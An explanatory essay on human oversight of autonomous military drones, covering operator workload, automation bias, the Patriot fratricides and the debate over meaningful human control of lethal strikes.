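The 3 per cent figure could be too low. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers used an average for visual workload, taken from a model of a different task, supervising a single aircraft. That average did not rise when the display became crowded, so the estimates may have missed some overloads. The sensors may also have made the figure too high at times, because stress raises heart rate and breathing, and the software seems to have counted some of the stress on 16 November as physical work.

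The commanders' self-ratings cannot resolve the question. They were usually lower than the sensor-based estimates, even during the visitors' tour, when the commander rated stress at six out of seven but reported only a moderate workload. The next day, a distraction prevented the one planned self-rating that would have coincided with a high estimate.

The targets were also much easier to identify than real ones. AprilTags, printed black-and-white codes that cameras can read easily, stood in for civilians, enemy fighters and bombs. When a drone read a tag, the software looked up its meaning and put the right symbol on the commander's display, so the commander never had to study blurred video to decide whether someone was a soldier or a farmer. Adams and colleagues expect that live video would add to the workload, and that less reliable recognition might too.

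No one made a real decision to kill, either. Vehicles "neutralised" an enemy by exchanging a Bluetooth signal with a device beside the printed code. A wrong choice could have spoiled the mission but not killed a civilian, so the commanders had less reason to hesitate or check again.

Here too, the "single human" commander had help. Other team members laid out the vehicles, changed drone batteries and watched for safety problems. One set up the software that passed on the commander's orders, and another told the commander which plans and tasks to start. The study does not report how many people were on the team.

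OFFSET showed that an expert with good software can direct about 100 small vehicles that operate mostly on their own. Its only two commanders were both developers of the system, so the results don't show how an ordinary soldier would manage after a few weeks of training. OFFSET also provides little evidence that one person could properly approve attacks by 100 armed drones.

### When the number of drones keeps changing

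Most experiments keep the number of drones fixed, but in combat it changes as crews launch new drones and lose others. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to such changes. The 34 participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. In each clip, one drone vanished, and the participant named its colour and then rated the workload from 1 to 7.

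In the first study, 16 people watched groups of four to 20 drones, and the number changed by no more than two between clips. After an increase, people usually rated the workload the same as or lower than when the group had been that size all along. After a decrease, they usually rated it the same or higher. Watching 12 drones tended to feel harder just after watching 14 than after watching 10, as if some of the earlier effort had carried over.

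In the second study, 18 people watched groups of eight to 24 drones, and the number changed by up to 16 at a time. A change of four had a similar effect to the small changes in the first study. With a change of eight or more, the carry-over faded, possibly because people had to start afresh. Instead, accuracy got worse after a large increase and better after a large decrease. Some participants described sudden increases as stressful or said they had panicked.

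If the same is true in the field, crews that launch drones one at a time have a small advantage, because the operator's task grows gradually. Losing a few drones may ease the task less than one would expect from the smaller number. But the participants were volunteers who watched short recordings online and did not control anything. Hunt and colleagues also point out that a real system could often report a missing drone automatically, so operators would spend most of their time on other work.

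### Why there is no single ratio

Cummings and Mitchell note that people in earlier simulations controlled from one to 12 aircraft, depending on how much of the work the software did. The number also depends on what level of performance is acceptable, as a recent experiment illustrates.

In Xu, Garcia and colleagues' *FleetScape* (2026), six experienced drone pilots supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The pilots wore headsets that showed a three-dimensional model of the area. At intervals, the researchers paused the simulation, hid the display and asked the pilots what the drones were doing and what would happen next.

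| Drones | Inspection points per drone | Total points | Awareness of drones' status (out of 1) | Workload (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.6 | 198 | 0.86 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 38.2 | 382 | 0.63 | 5.8 |
| 15 | 32.1 | 482 | 0.61 | 6.3 |

The number of points inspected was still rising at 15 drones, but pilots' awareness of which drones were in trouble fell sharply between five and 10. Fifteen is therefore the best choice if only the number of inspections matters, and five is better if the pilot needs to know which drones are in trouble. One pilot said that five would be comfortable and 10 would be "pushing it", and that he would fly 15 only in a simulator. With 15 drones, pilots tended to stop improving the plan and wait for alerts. Six people are too few to establish exact numbers, but Xu and colleagues found the same general pattern in the pilots' comments.

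Rules can also limit how many drones one person flies, even if that person could handle more. *GURU* (2026) notes that American civil rules prohibit one person from flying more than one small drone at a time without a waiver.

For armed drones, the number of decisions may matter more than the number of aircraft. If a person needs one minute to check each target, they can approve at most 60 strikes an hour, or 42 if they spend 70 per cent of the hour checking targets. Those limits are the same for 10 drones as for 100. More autonomy would let the operator keep more drones in the air, but it would not make the checks faster.

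The number of drones matters most when several find targets at the same time. If 10 drones find targets in the same minute and a proper check takes one minute, the last drone waits nine minutes for its check to begin. The operator could instead approve all 10 by spending six seconds on each, but such short checks make automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately, much more likely.

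## What happens to people's judgement when the drone flies itself?

Software that flies the drone gives the operator more time to think, but the operator's decisions do not always improve. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in a 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to a person, who has to handle the hardest situations and otherwise watches a machine that rarely fails. People are bad at this kind of watching, and they lose practice at the skills they will need when the machine does fail.

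Software now does more of the flying in small drones. The operator still makes most of the judgements about what a target is, but has less reason to follow the flight closely.

### Boredom

People find it hard to stay alert for rare events. In Task & Purpose's *Army looks at vibrating seats and ‘3D sound’*, Bethany Ranes, a scientist at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, says drone operators have traditionally been bored for very long periods and then suddenly had to "act very quickly and decisively".

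A pilot who flies an FPV by hand for five minutes has no time to get bored. Boredom becomes a risk when drones circle and wait for a target, as Pasika's do, or fly themselves for 25 minutes to reach one. Fear may help crews near the front stay alert, but lack of sleep makes that harder.

We can learn little about boredom from recent experiments because they keep people busy. In *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024), for example, a simulated robot strayed from its path every five seconds, and each trial lasted two and a half minutes. An operator who copes well with that might still miss the only target to appear in three hours.

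### Losing track of the situation

Mica Endsley developed the standard three-level account of situation awareness. In a 1995 experiment, she and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task and then made the software fail. People with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide what to do next. Endsley and Kiris blamed the poorer awareness mainly on the change from actively working through the problem to passively watching. A pilot no longer has to know that a hill is there when the drone steers around it by itself.

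Giving one person more drones can have a similar effect. In the inspection experiment by Xu and colleagues, pilots' average score for predicting what the drones would do next fell from 0.83 out of 1 with five drones to 0.75 with 10 and 0.61 with 15.

More autonomy does not always reduce a pilot's awareness. *Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025) describes a study of qualified pilots flying real drones between hospitals, cancer centres and test ranges in New York State. It found few differences in the pilots' awareness as the drones became more autonomous. But the study had few pilots and few highly autonomous flights, so it could easily have missed an effect.

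The operator's remaining role probably matters more than the amount of automation. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which performance improved most when drones asked for consent before acting. Manual control did not reduce operators' workload, and full automation left them too detached. A request for consent makes the operator look at the situation at least briefly, whereas a system that acts unless the operator vetoes it does not.

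### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead an operator to approve a strike because the software has wrongly marked a farm vehicle as a tank, or to overlook people near the target because the software has not marked them.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using advice that the researchers said came from either an AI or a human analyst. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introduction to a drone's software might therefore make some operators more confident without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

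In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft from its wings and tail, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed the advice and switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. In a statistical model that covered only rounds with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

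Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice about 45 per cent of the time, but this is probably too high. The figure counts anyone who kept their first answer as having rejected the advice, apparently including people whose answer the AI had just confirmed. With five easier rounds per cadet and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 rounds should have included AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it almost certainly includes the many rounds in which the AI and the cadet agreed.

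The test may also understate automation bias among drone operators. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, but someone using a Hornet sees the software's green markings immediately and may never form a separate opinion. High workload can make this worse. Rebensky and colleagues cite research in which busy people relied more on automation even when they had little trust in it.

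Accurate software also makes people less careful. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues concluded that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose software marks 100 targets and gets 10 wrong, and the operator catches eight of the errors, so two wrong strikes go ahead. If better software makes two errors and a less careful operator catches one, one wrong strike goes ahead instead of two, but the operator prevents one instead of eight.

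Teaching operators simply to distrust the machine would create a different problem. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this.

### Fading skill

Pilots who rely on automation get less practice at flying. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the known risks, but its experiment with US Army aviators was too short to measure it.

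FPV pilots who use terminal guidance would probably lose their skill at the final approach first. They would then be out of practice when fog or a damaged camera prevents the software from locking on. Pilots who train mainly with the autonomous modes may never acquire the skill.

Losing piloting skill matters less for a cheap attack drone than for an aircraft with people on board. If the software fails, the crew can give up the drone and launch another, which may cost less than keeping every pilot in practice. But a spare drone does not make up for lost skill at recognising targets. An operator who only confirms what software has marked gets little practice at finding what it has missed.

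### When control changes hands

An operator who has been watching passively may suddenly have to take over a difficult task. Suppose guidance fails when an FPV is 200 metres from its target and flying at 60 km/h. The pilot has 12 seconds to notice the failure, understand the picture and correct the course, and a signal delay can take up two or three of those seconds. If the drone is inside a jammed area, the pilot cannot take over.

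The problem is worse with several drones, because one cause can affect all of them. Jamming or a faulty software update could make five drones need help at the same moment, even if each one rarely does.

Vogl and colleagues studied how pilots are affected by the way control passes between them and the software. In a desktop simulator, 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, had to watch warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a moving circle on a target and manage fuel, all at once. The software could take over one of these tasks when the pilot's estimated workload rose too high, and give one back when it fell too low. In half of the ten-minute sessions, the software suggested the change and the pilot decided. In the other half, it made the change automatically.

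The simulator paused from time to time while the pilots answered questions about the situation. They scored 0.82 to 0.85 out of 1 on comprehension questions when they had a choice about the change, and 0.57 to 0.70 when the software forced it. They also did better at the radio task and spent less time checking on the fuel task while the software was running it.

Part of the difference in comprehension may come from the questions. One was about which tasks the software had recently controlled, which is easier to remember for someone who approved each change. On questions about what the instruments showed at that moment, pilots did slightly better after forced changes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that consent helps people keep track of which tasks the software is controlling, but weaker evidence that it improves their understanding of everything else.

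Asking the operator for consent also takes time. Vogl and colleagues accept that software may have to take over without consent in an emergency, for example to avoid a collision. A small drone that has lost its radio link has to act without consent because it cannot contact its operator.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The main military precedent is the Patriot, an American air-defence system that can identify and engage aircraft and missiles largely automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets that the system had mistaken for enemy missiles, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). One Patriot destroyed a British Tornado on 23 March, killing its two crew, and another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot (Bertuccelli, *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, 2004).

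A third shootdown nearly happened on 25 March, when a Patriot's radar locked on to an American F-16 near Najaf, Iraq. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported that the pilot fired first and disabled the battery, injuring nobody. Breaking Defense counts 11 Patriot launches, so nearly one in five brought down an allied aircraft.

The crews had the power to stop the system. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* partly blames what it calls "undisciplined automation". Designers automated every function they could and left the operators to monitor the process and override it when it was wrong. Research and experience indicated that people do this job poorly.

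Hawley (2017), a psychologist who led the Army's efforts to make Patriot crews more vigilant after the shootdowns, stressed training. In a passage quoted by Breaking Defense, he wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". By his account, a person at the controls makes little difference if that person cannot tell when the system is wrong.

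Human judgement was only one cause of the Patriot shootdowns. A British inquiry, summarised in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, also pointed to how the Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing and the battery's autonomous operation. The Tornado was not broadcasting the signal that would have identified it as friendly. Horowitz and Kahn add that established practice favoured the automated settings. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, also treats the Patriot as a case of bias caused by an organisation's policies and procedures. Better-trained crews might have prevented the shootdowns, but so might different firing rules or a working signal from the Tornado.

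A Patriot battery is an imperfect comparison for a small attack drone. Its crew sees radar tracks rather than video of the target, and has only seconds to act against what may be a missile heading for the battery. An FPV operator attacking a parked truck usually has more time and can call off the attack without endangering the crew. Interceptor drones are a closer match because their crews defend against fast-approaching targets, sometimes dozens at once, in airspace they may share with friendly aircraft.

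### Which remedies work?

The simplest remedy is to alert the operator only when a drone needs attention. Bahodi and colleagues tested this with 21 people, mostly students, who supervised three or six simulated robots. In some trials a warning icon appeared when a robot left its path, and in others participants had to notice the deviation on the map. With six robots, the warnings cut the median number of complete breakdowns per trial from two to zero, and people reacted about two seconds sooner. With three robots, people reacted about one second sooner, but the number of breakdowns did not clearly differ.

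Alerts could therefore shorten the long waits that Cummings and Mitchell measured. But the simulated system always detected when a robot had strayed, and a real drone may not detect that it has locked on to the wrong vehicle. Participants also tended to fixate on the alerts, and an operator who relies on them could miss any failure that does not trigger one. Frequent false alarms would teach people to ignore the alerts.

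Sound and touch can convey a warning without adding to a crowded screen. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), Wang, Xing and colleagues tested a vibrating vest on 18 students and researchers. In the drone scenario, up to three simulated aircraft flew towards the participant's own drone, and the position of the vibration on the vest showed the direction of each. Average self-rated awareness rose from 16.0 with screens alone to 21.5 with the vest, while workload ratings barely changed.

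However, participants gave the same average rating of 21.5 when the screens were off and they had only the vest. That suggests the ratings partly reflect how simple or clear the task felt. Participants also reported how many drones had approached and from where, but Wang and colleagues analysed only the ratings, not the accuracy of these reports. Every hazard came with a sound in all versions of the test, so the results don't show whether a vest would alert an operator whose attention had drifted.

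Touch cues can also confuse people. In early tests, sweeping vibrations worked for a single hazard but were hard to interpret when there were several hazards at once, so the researchers switched to short pulses at fixed points. The US Army planned to demonstrate sound and touch cues to drone operators, but its researchers told Task & Purpose that they were still working out what information to convey.

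The evidence for explaining what the software is doing is more mixed. In half of the Army sessions, an extra panel showed the pilot's estimated workload and the levels at which the software would take over or return a task. On average, pilots rated their workload about the same with and without the panel, and their anticipation scores were much higher with it (0.54 to 0.72, compared with 0.21 to 0.36). Comprehension fell with the panel, mostly when the software forced the changes. Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the panel by default and conclude that it increased workload and made events harder to anticipate, but their own averages do not support either conclusion.

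An explanation can still add to workload, because the operator has to read it, and it can make a wrong recommendation more convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that oversimplified or demanding explanations can encourage misplaced trust, and that the most effective designs make people check the software's output for themselves. For example, a drone's software could require the operator to classify a vehicle before it shows its answer. This would probably reduce automation bias, but it would also slow each decision.

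Adaptive automation is meant to avoid both boredom and overload by changing how much the software does as the operator's workload changes. This depends on measuring workload reliably in real time, and Vogl and colleagues describe body sensors as too noisy for that at present. They instead used a computer model that could estimate workload five seconds ahead because it had the simulation's script of upcoming events, which would not exist in combat. Every session of their experiment used adaptive automation, so it compared ways of handing over control and could not show whether adapting to workload is better than keeping a fixed division of tasks. Each adjustment is also a handoff, so frequent adjustments could add to the operator's workload.

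Training drone operators on software failures makes sense, but there is little direct evidence that it works. If the software wrongly marks one target in 100 and an operator checks 20 a week, they will see an error about once every five weeks. A simulator could show them ten errors in an afternoon, including decoys and civilian vehicles marked as targets, and real targets the software missed.

The West Point results are encouraging but do not prove that training works. Kahn and colleagues think military education helps explain why the cadets made fewer errors. But neither knowledge of AI nor accuracy in the practice rounds predicted who would follow wrong advice, and the cadets may have differed from the public before they enrolled. The cadets did pay more attention than the public to how well tested their adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the researchers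 described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. The public changed their answers at almost the same rate in both cases.

That kind of judgement helps only if the description is accurate. A test result can quickly become misleading because camouflage and drone software change often. CSET recommends keeping the design of controls consistent when systems change, so that users do not have to relearn them. Operators would still need practice with the new mistakes each version makes.

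## What is meaningful human control when nobody is flying?

Meaningful human control requires people to have enough knowledge, time and power over the use of force to direct it and answer for it. Flying the drone does not guarantee this. A pilot who steers an FPV into a car on the navigator's instruction may know almost nothing about who is inside. A commander who sends a drone to bomb an isolated ammunition store may know a great deal about the attack, even if software flies the whole route.

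### Where the idea came from

The British campaign group Article 36 proposed meaningful human control in April 2013, in response to what it saw as an ambiguity in British policy. Ministers had told Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But in 2011 the Ministry of Defence had described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that letting such an aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step". It considered this legal if the system could properly assess the requirements of international humanitarian law.

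Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) points out that a person always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, so those limits alone cannot make control meaningful. The group wanted people to control each attack. Those planning it should know about the target area, why the system suggested a particular object, what the mission is for and what the weapon will do in that area. An operator should have to take a positive action to start the attack, and the people involved should answer for the result. One attack could include several targets, but control would stop being meaningful if the weapon carried out several attacks that each needed a new assessment of the target and its surroundings.

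The British government did not accept this standard. In June 2013 a minister told Parliament that a few defensive systems could run automatically, but that a person was always involved in setting their parameters, according to Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013). Article 36 had just called this kind of control insufficient, and the two sides still disagree about it.

Others soon took up the idea. Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, told the Human Rights Council that people should retain "meaningful control over weapons of war", as IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group* reported. In a later briefing for members of Parliament, Article 36 (2015) added that control must amount to more than pressing a button when prompted by a computer, but nobody had yet explained in detail how much more.

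### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to supply the missing theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from work on free will by Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia of going outside may see every reason to help a person in the street and still be unable to do it, so the process behind their inaction does not respond to reasons in the right way.

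Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to soldiers, software and weapons as a single decision-making system. They set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts on which those reasons depend.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do, and must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

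Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy ammunition trucks on a supply road. The commander has no reason to attack a truck that turns out to be an ambulance, and has a strong reason to wait if a bus carrying civilians is passing. The drone satisfies the tracking condition if it would spare the ambulance and wait for the bus to pass.

A record of successful strikes is not enough to prove that a drone would spare civilian targets. A drone might have destroyed ten ammunition trucks because its software had learned to recognise their canvas covers. It would have attacked a covered farm truck just as readily, but none passed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of image software that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It gave good results, but it mistook a husky in the snow for a wolf. The two philosophers do not require perfect reliability, but people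 have to decide how much is enough for a given use.

A drone can respond to an operator's immediate intention while ignoring the broader purpose. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes this distinction, which comes from work by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio. Terminal guidance serves the immediate intention by keeping the drone on the vehicle the operator marked. But if the vehicle stops beside a crowd, the drone still follows it, even though the operator also wanted to avoid killing civilians.

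Tracing can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. An engineer might know that the software confuses farm trucks with army trucks, but assume that commanders will use it only where there are no farms. The commander might accept responsibility for the strikes, but believe the software can tell the difference. Then no one both understands the drone and feels responsible for its use. If it destroys a farm truck, there is what philosophers call a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

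To close this gap, the commander has to learn about the fault before launch, early enough to choose a different road or weapon. Naming a culprit in advance would not close it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that users have a duty to check whether a system will let them act as they should, and designers a duty to make this check possible. If the operator could not have known about the fault, responsibility may shift to the designers, as *Human-controllable AI* (2025) also notes. For a drone unit that receives new software every few weeks, the check would have to include what each update changed.

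Meeting both conditions does not make an attack lawful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war may have full control of it, and is therefore guilty of what it does. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* reports the opposing view that a system must respond to reasons that actually justify an action, not merely to whatever motivates the person in charge. If Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are right, a rule requiring only human control would not forbid deliberate crimes, so it could supplement the existing laws of war but not replace them.

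### When people can exercise control

Before launch, a commander can limit the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes. These limits guard against different mistakes. Restricting the drone to armoured vehicles protects people in cars only if the recognition software works. An area limit protects a village even if recognition fails, but the drone has to determine its position, which is harder without satellite navigation. A time limit prevents strikes based on old information. A limit on strikes matters little for a single FPV, which can attack only once, but it can stop a bomber or a group of ten drones from repeating an error.

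During the flight, an operator may be able to approve a strike, veto it or recall the drone. All three require a working radio link and an attentive operator. Recall is useful even after a careful approval, because a child may walk up to the target in the 30 seconds an FPV needs to cover the last 500 metres.

Designers exercise control long before the drone flies. They decide how certain the software must be before it attacks, whether it checks for people near a target, and what the drone does if it loses contact. An operator may never learn about these decisions, let alone be able to change them. Testing can reveal their effects, but only under the conditions the testers thought to include.

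Commanders therefore need to know a good deal before they can set sensible limits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider. It includes whether the weapon can comply with the law where it will be used, whether staff could switch it off immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its supervisors are trained.

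### Can limits set before launch be enough?

The best argument for relying on limits set before launch is that people often judge better before a mission than during it. Suppose a reconnaissance drone has watched armoured vehicles in an open field, far from any houses. A commander has time to study the video, consult a lawyer and ask where friendly troops are. The commander then launches a drone that is allowed to attack one armoured vehicle in that field within five minutes, and must crash on empty ground if it has not attacked by then. A tired operator who approves the same strike from a few seconds of broken video might add very little to the commander's judgment.

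Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a version of this argument by Roorda, who thinks that NATO's targeting procedures can preserve meaningful human control even if nobody takes part in the final attack. In Roorda's view, commanders who follow the procedures will use autonomous weapons only where the weapons behave as intended, and commanders who use them elsewhere are clearly to blame. *Meaningful human command* (2023) explores a related method, in which commanders write "advance control directives" before deploying an autonomous system.

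Choosing the right setting can also make up for some of the software's weaknesses. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a self-driving car that copes badly with cyclists could still be under control on a road that cyclists cannot enter. By the same reasoning, a drone that cannot recognise civilians is less dangerous over sea that a navy has watched and closed than over a market town.

The case against relying on limits set before launch is that they depend on what the commander expects, and the situation can change before the drone attacks. Soldiers may surrender, a medic may reach the wounded, or a family may drive into the area. The commander may therefore have judged the mission carefully but not the attack that takes place. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the user of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit,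 or when and where. Some writers, including Peter Asaro, therefore insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it begins.

The danger grows with the length of the mission. If civilian vehicles enter an area at random, on average once every two hours, the chance that at least one arrives during a five-minute mission is about 4 per cent. Over two hours, which is how long a Russian V2U can stay in the air, the chance is 63 per cent. A commander could reasonably assume that nothing will change in five minutes, but something probably will over two hours.

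Article 36 also raises an objection that better sensors would not answer. The law forbids attacks that cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage, but it gives no formula for "excessive", so someone has to make a moral judgement about each case. A commander can make that judgement in advance for one known vehicle in an empty field, but hardly for every vehicle that might appear in a district over an afternoon.

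The strike that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 illustrates the danger. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which draws on New York Times reporting, Russian operators chose the site and the drone reportedly chose its own target there, but it fell short and exploded near a petrol station. An operator watching the video might have refused to approve the attack, but one who approved it could not have prevented the drone from falling short. The deaths are therefore stronger evidence against using such a drone in a city than against relying on limits set in advance everywhere.

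Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a middle position. They agree with Roorda that control doesn't have to be close to the attack in time or space, but doubt that official procedures ensure commanders understand these weapons. In 2018 they concluded that existing robots that started attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control. Recognition software has improved since then, but it still makes the kinds of error that worried them. Limits set in advance seem sufficient only if the commander can confidently rule out the changes that the drone would fail to notice.

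### Approval of each strike

A drone that waits for an operator's permission to attack meets Article 36's demand for a positive action. It also gives the operator a chance to notice what the software missed, for example that a truck is an ambulance. The drone satisfies the tracking condition only if the operator can see enough, has time to think and can refuse without a timer or default setting overriding the decision.

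Permission can also go out of date, and Swarmer's once-a-minute radio link may be too slow for an operator to withdraw it in time. The three drones at Camp Blanding hit separate targets at the same time, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*. The operator could have considered each target in advance, but nobody can closely watch three final approaches at once, so for the last few seconds those attacks also relied on limits set beforehand.

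Tracing requires the operator to know how the software chooses and follows targets, and what information the screen leaves out. Someone who approves strikes without this knowledge may take the blame for errors that only the manufacturer could have foreseen.

### A timed veto

An attentive operator with one drone and ten seconds to veto its strike may have almost as much control as one who must approve each strike. But if the operator with the veto doesn't respond in time, the drone strikes.

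This is a serious tracking failure. The drone should hold fire if the operator would have seen a reason to stop, but it does so only if the operator sees the reason in time and presses the button. If three drones mark targets at the same time and each check takes ten seconds, two of the timers run out before the operator has finished checking. Designers can reduce the problem by making the drone abort when the link breaks, but this removes much of its resistance to jamming.

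Tracing responsibility is also awkward. An army can name the operator as responsible, but it would be unfair to blame someone for failing to veto a strike they had no time to examine. Whoever chose the ten-second timer and the number of drones is more plausibly responsible. Giving the operator only a veto is easiest to defend for interceptors above open country, where the target is an uncrewed Shahed and people could die if the interceptor waits for approval.

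### Free selection inside a drawn area

A Swedish test in early 2026 came close to the third design, in which people draw an area and the drone chooses what to attack inside it. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that the drone relied on a map drawn by people. The defence company BAE Systems Bofors supplied the drone, a low-cost loitering munition (a weapon that searches from the air before it attacks), and the Swedish start-up Scaleout Systems supplied the software.

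Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes the mission, which began when someone pressed a button to start the system. The drone searched for about 200 seconds and located possible targets. It ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds and needed no radio contact. A pilot stood by to take over but did not have to.

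People had a lot of influence over this attack because they set the area and the mission's parameters, and the short flight left little time for circumstances to change. The test is a good illustration of the case for setting limits in advance, at least on a range where the organisers could keep everyone away from the target.

The ranking shows that the drone could prioritize one vehicle over another, but it is weaker evidence that the drone could respond to a commander's reasons in combat. The published accounts do not describe a test in which the drone had to hold fire because a civilian was standing beside the target or the vehicle's crew was surrendering. A commander would need such tests before relying on the drone to hold fire in those situations.

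Scaleout's post *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes the software in more detail, as used in a demonstration at Karlskoga that Tom's Hardware treats as a separate event. The target types are a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. The software scores each detected object using criteria that people can set for each mission. If a higher-scoring object comes into view, the drone can switch to it without human approval. The commander therefore approves a way of ranking targets instead of a specific target, and may not be able to predict which one the drone will attack.

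The company also acknowledges that fog made detection harder, and that Arctic conditions, camouflage and new types of target can make its models perform worse. Tracing requires that whoever draws the map knows this. A commander who has seen only the successful video might not know to postpone a mission in fog.

In the test, a standby pilot could in principle have intervened. Under heavy jamming, which is the main reason for building such a drone, the pilot could not. The combat version would then have less human control than the demonstration, even with the same software and map.

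Weapons of this general kind are not new. Amir mentions the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that searches for and attacks enemy radars. Few civilian objects emit signals like an air-defence radar's, so a commander can predict fairly well what a Harpy will attack. It is much harder to predict what a camera-guided drone will pick out among the trucks, tractors and vans on a busy road.

### Twenty drones and 30 seconds

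Approving each strike can become a formality if one person supervises too many drones, even though it seems to offer the most control. Suppose an operator supervises 20 drones, and each needs a decision every 10 minutes. That makes 120 decisions an hour, or one every 30 seconds. An operator who spent the full 30 seconds on each would have no time to rest or do anything else. Keeping to the 70 per cent limit on busy time leaves 21 seconds per decision.

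| Drones | Requests per hour | Seconds per request without rest | Seconds per request at 70 per cent busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 120 | 84 |
| 10 | 60 | 60 | 42 |
| 20 | 120 | 30 | 21 |
| 40 | 240 | 15 | 10.5 |

An operator with 30 seconds might spend five finding the drone on the map and reading its request, ten looking at the vehicle, ten looking for people nearby and five deciding. That could be enough if the target is a tank in an open field and the picture is clear. But it leaves no time to compare the video with another drone's, ask whether friendly troops have moved, or wait for a truck to turn so that its markings become visible. It is also too short to consider all the information on Article 36's list, which includes the longer-term effects of the attack.

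The requests would also arrive irregularly. If they came at random and each check took 21 seconds, a request would wait about 25 seconds on average before the operator looked at it. A truck travelling at 60 km/h covers roughly 400 metres in that time. If every check took the full 30 seconds, the operator would never catch up after a busy spell, and the queue would keep growing.

The result depends on what the requests are about. Suppose only 12 of the 120 are about strikes, and the other 108 are routine requests about routes or batteries that take ten seconds each. The routine requests take up 18 minutes, leaving three and a half minutes for each strike. If software handled them, the operator could spend five minutes on each strike. Automation can therefore strengthen human control over force, as long as the army doesn't use the saved time to give the operator more drones.

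An operator who approves nearly every request may still be checking each one, since the software may nearly always be right. A better test than the approval rate would be to plant known errors in a realistic exercise, such as ambulances marked as army trucks, and count how many the operator rejects at different workloads. If an operator rejects nine out of ten with five drones but only three out of ten with 20, the approvals are much weaker evidence of human control in the second case, even though the button and the rules are the same.

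### Is the phrase too vague?

Critics of meaningful human control can point out that its supporters often disagree about what makes control meaningful. *Meaningful human control* (2021), which tries to make the idea usable for engineers, acknowledges this. Tracking and tracing narrow the question, but someone still has to decide whose reasons count, which ones matter and how reliably the drone must respond to them. That leaves an army room to describe almost any weapon as being under control.

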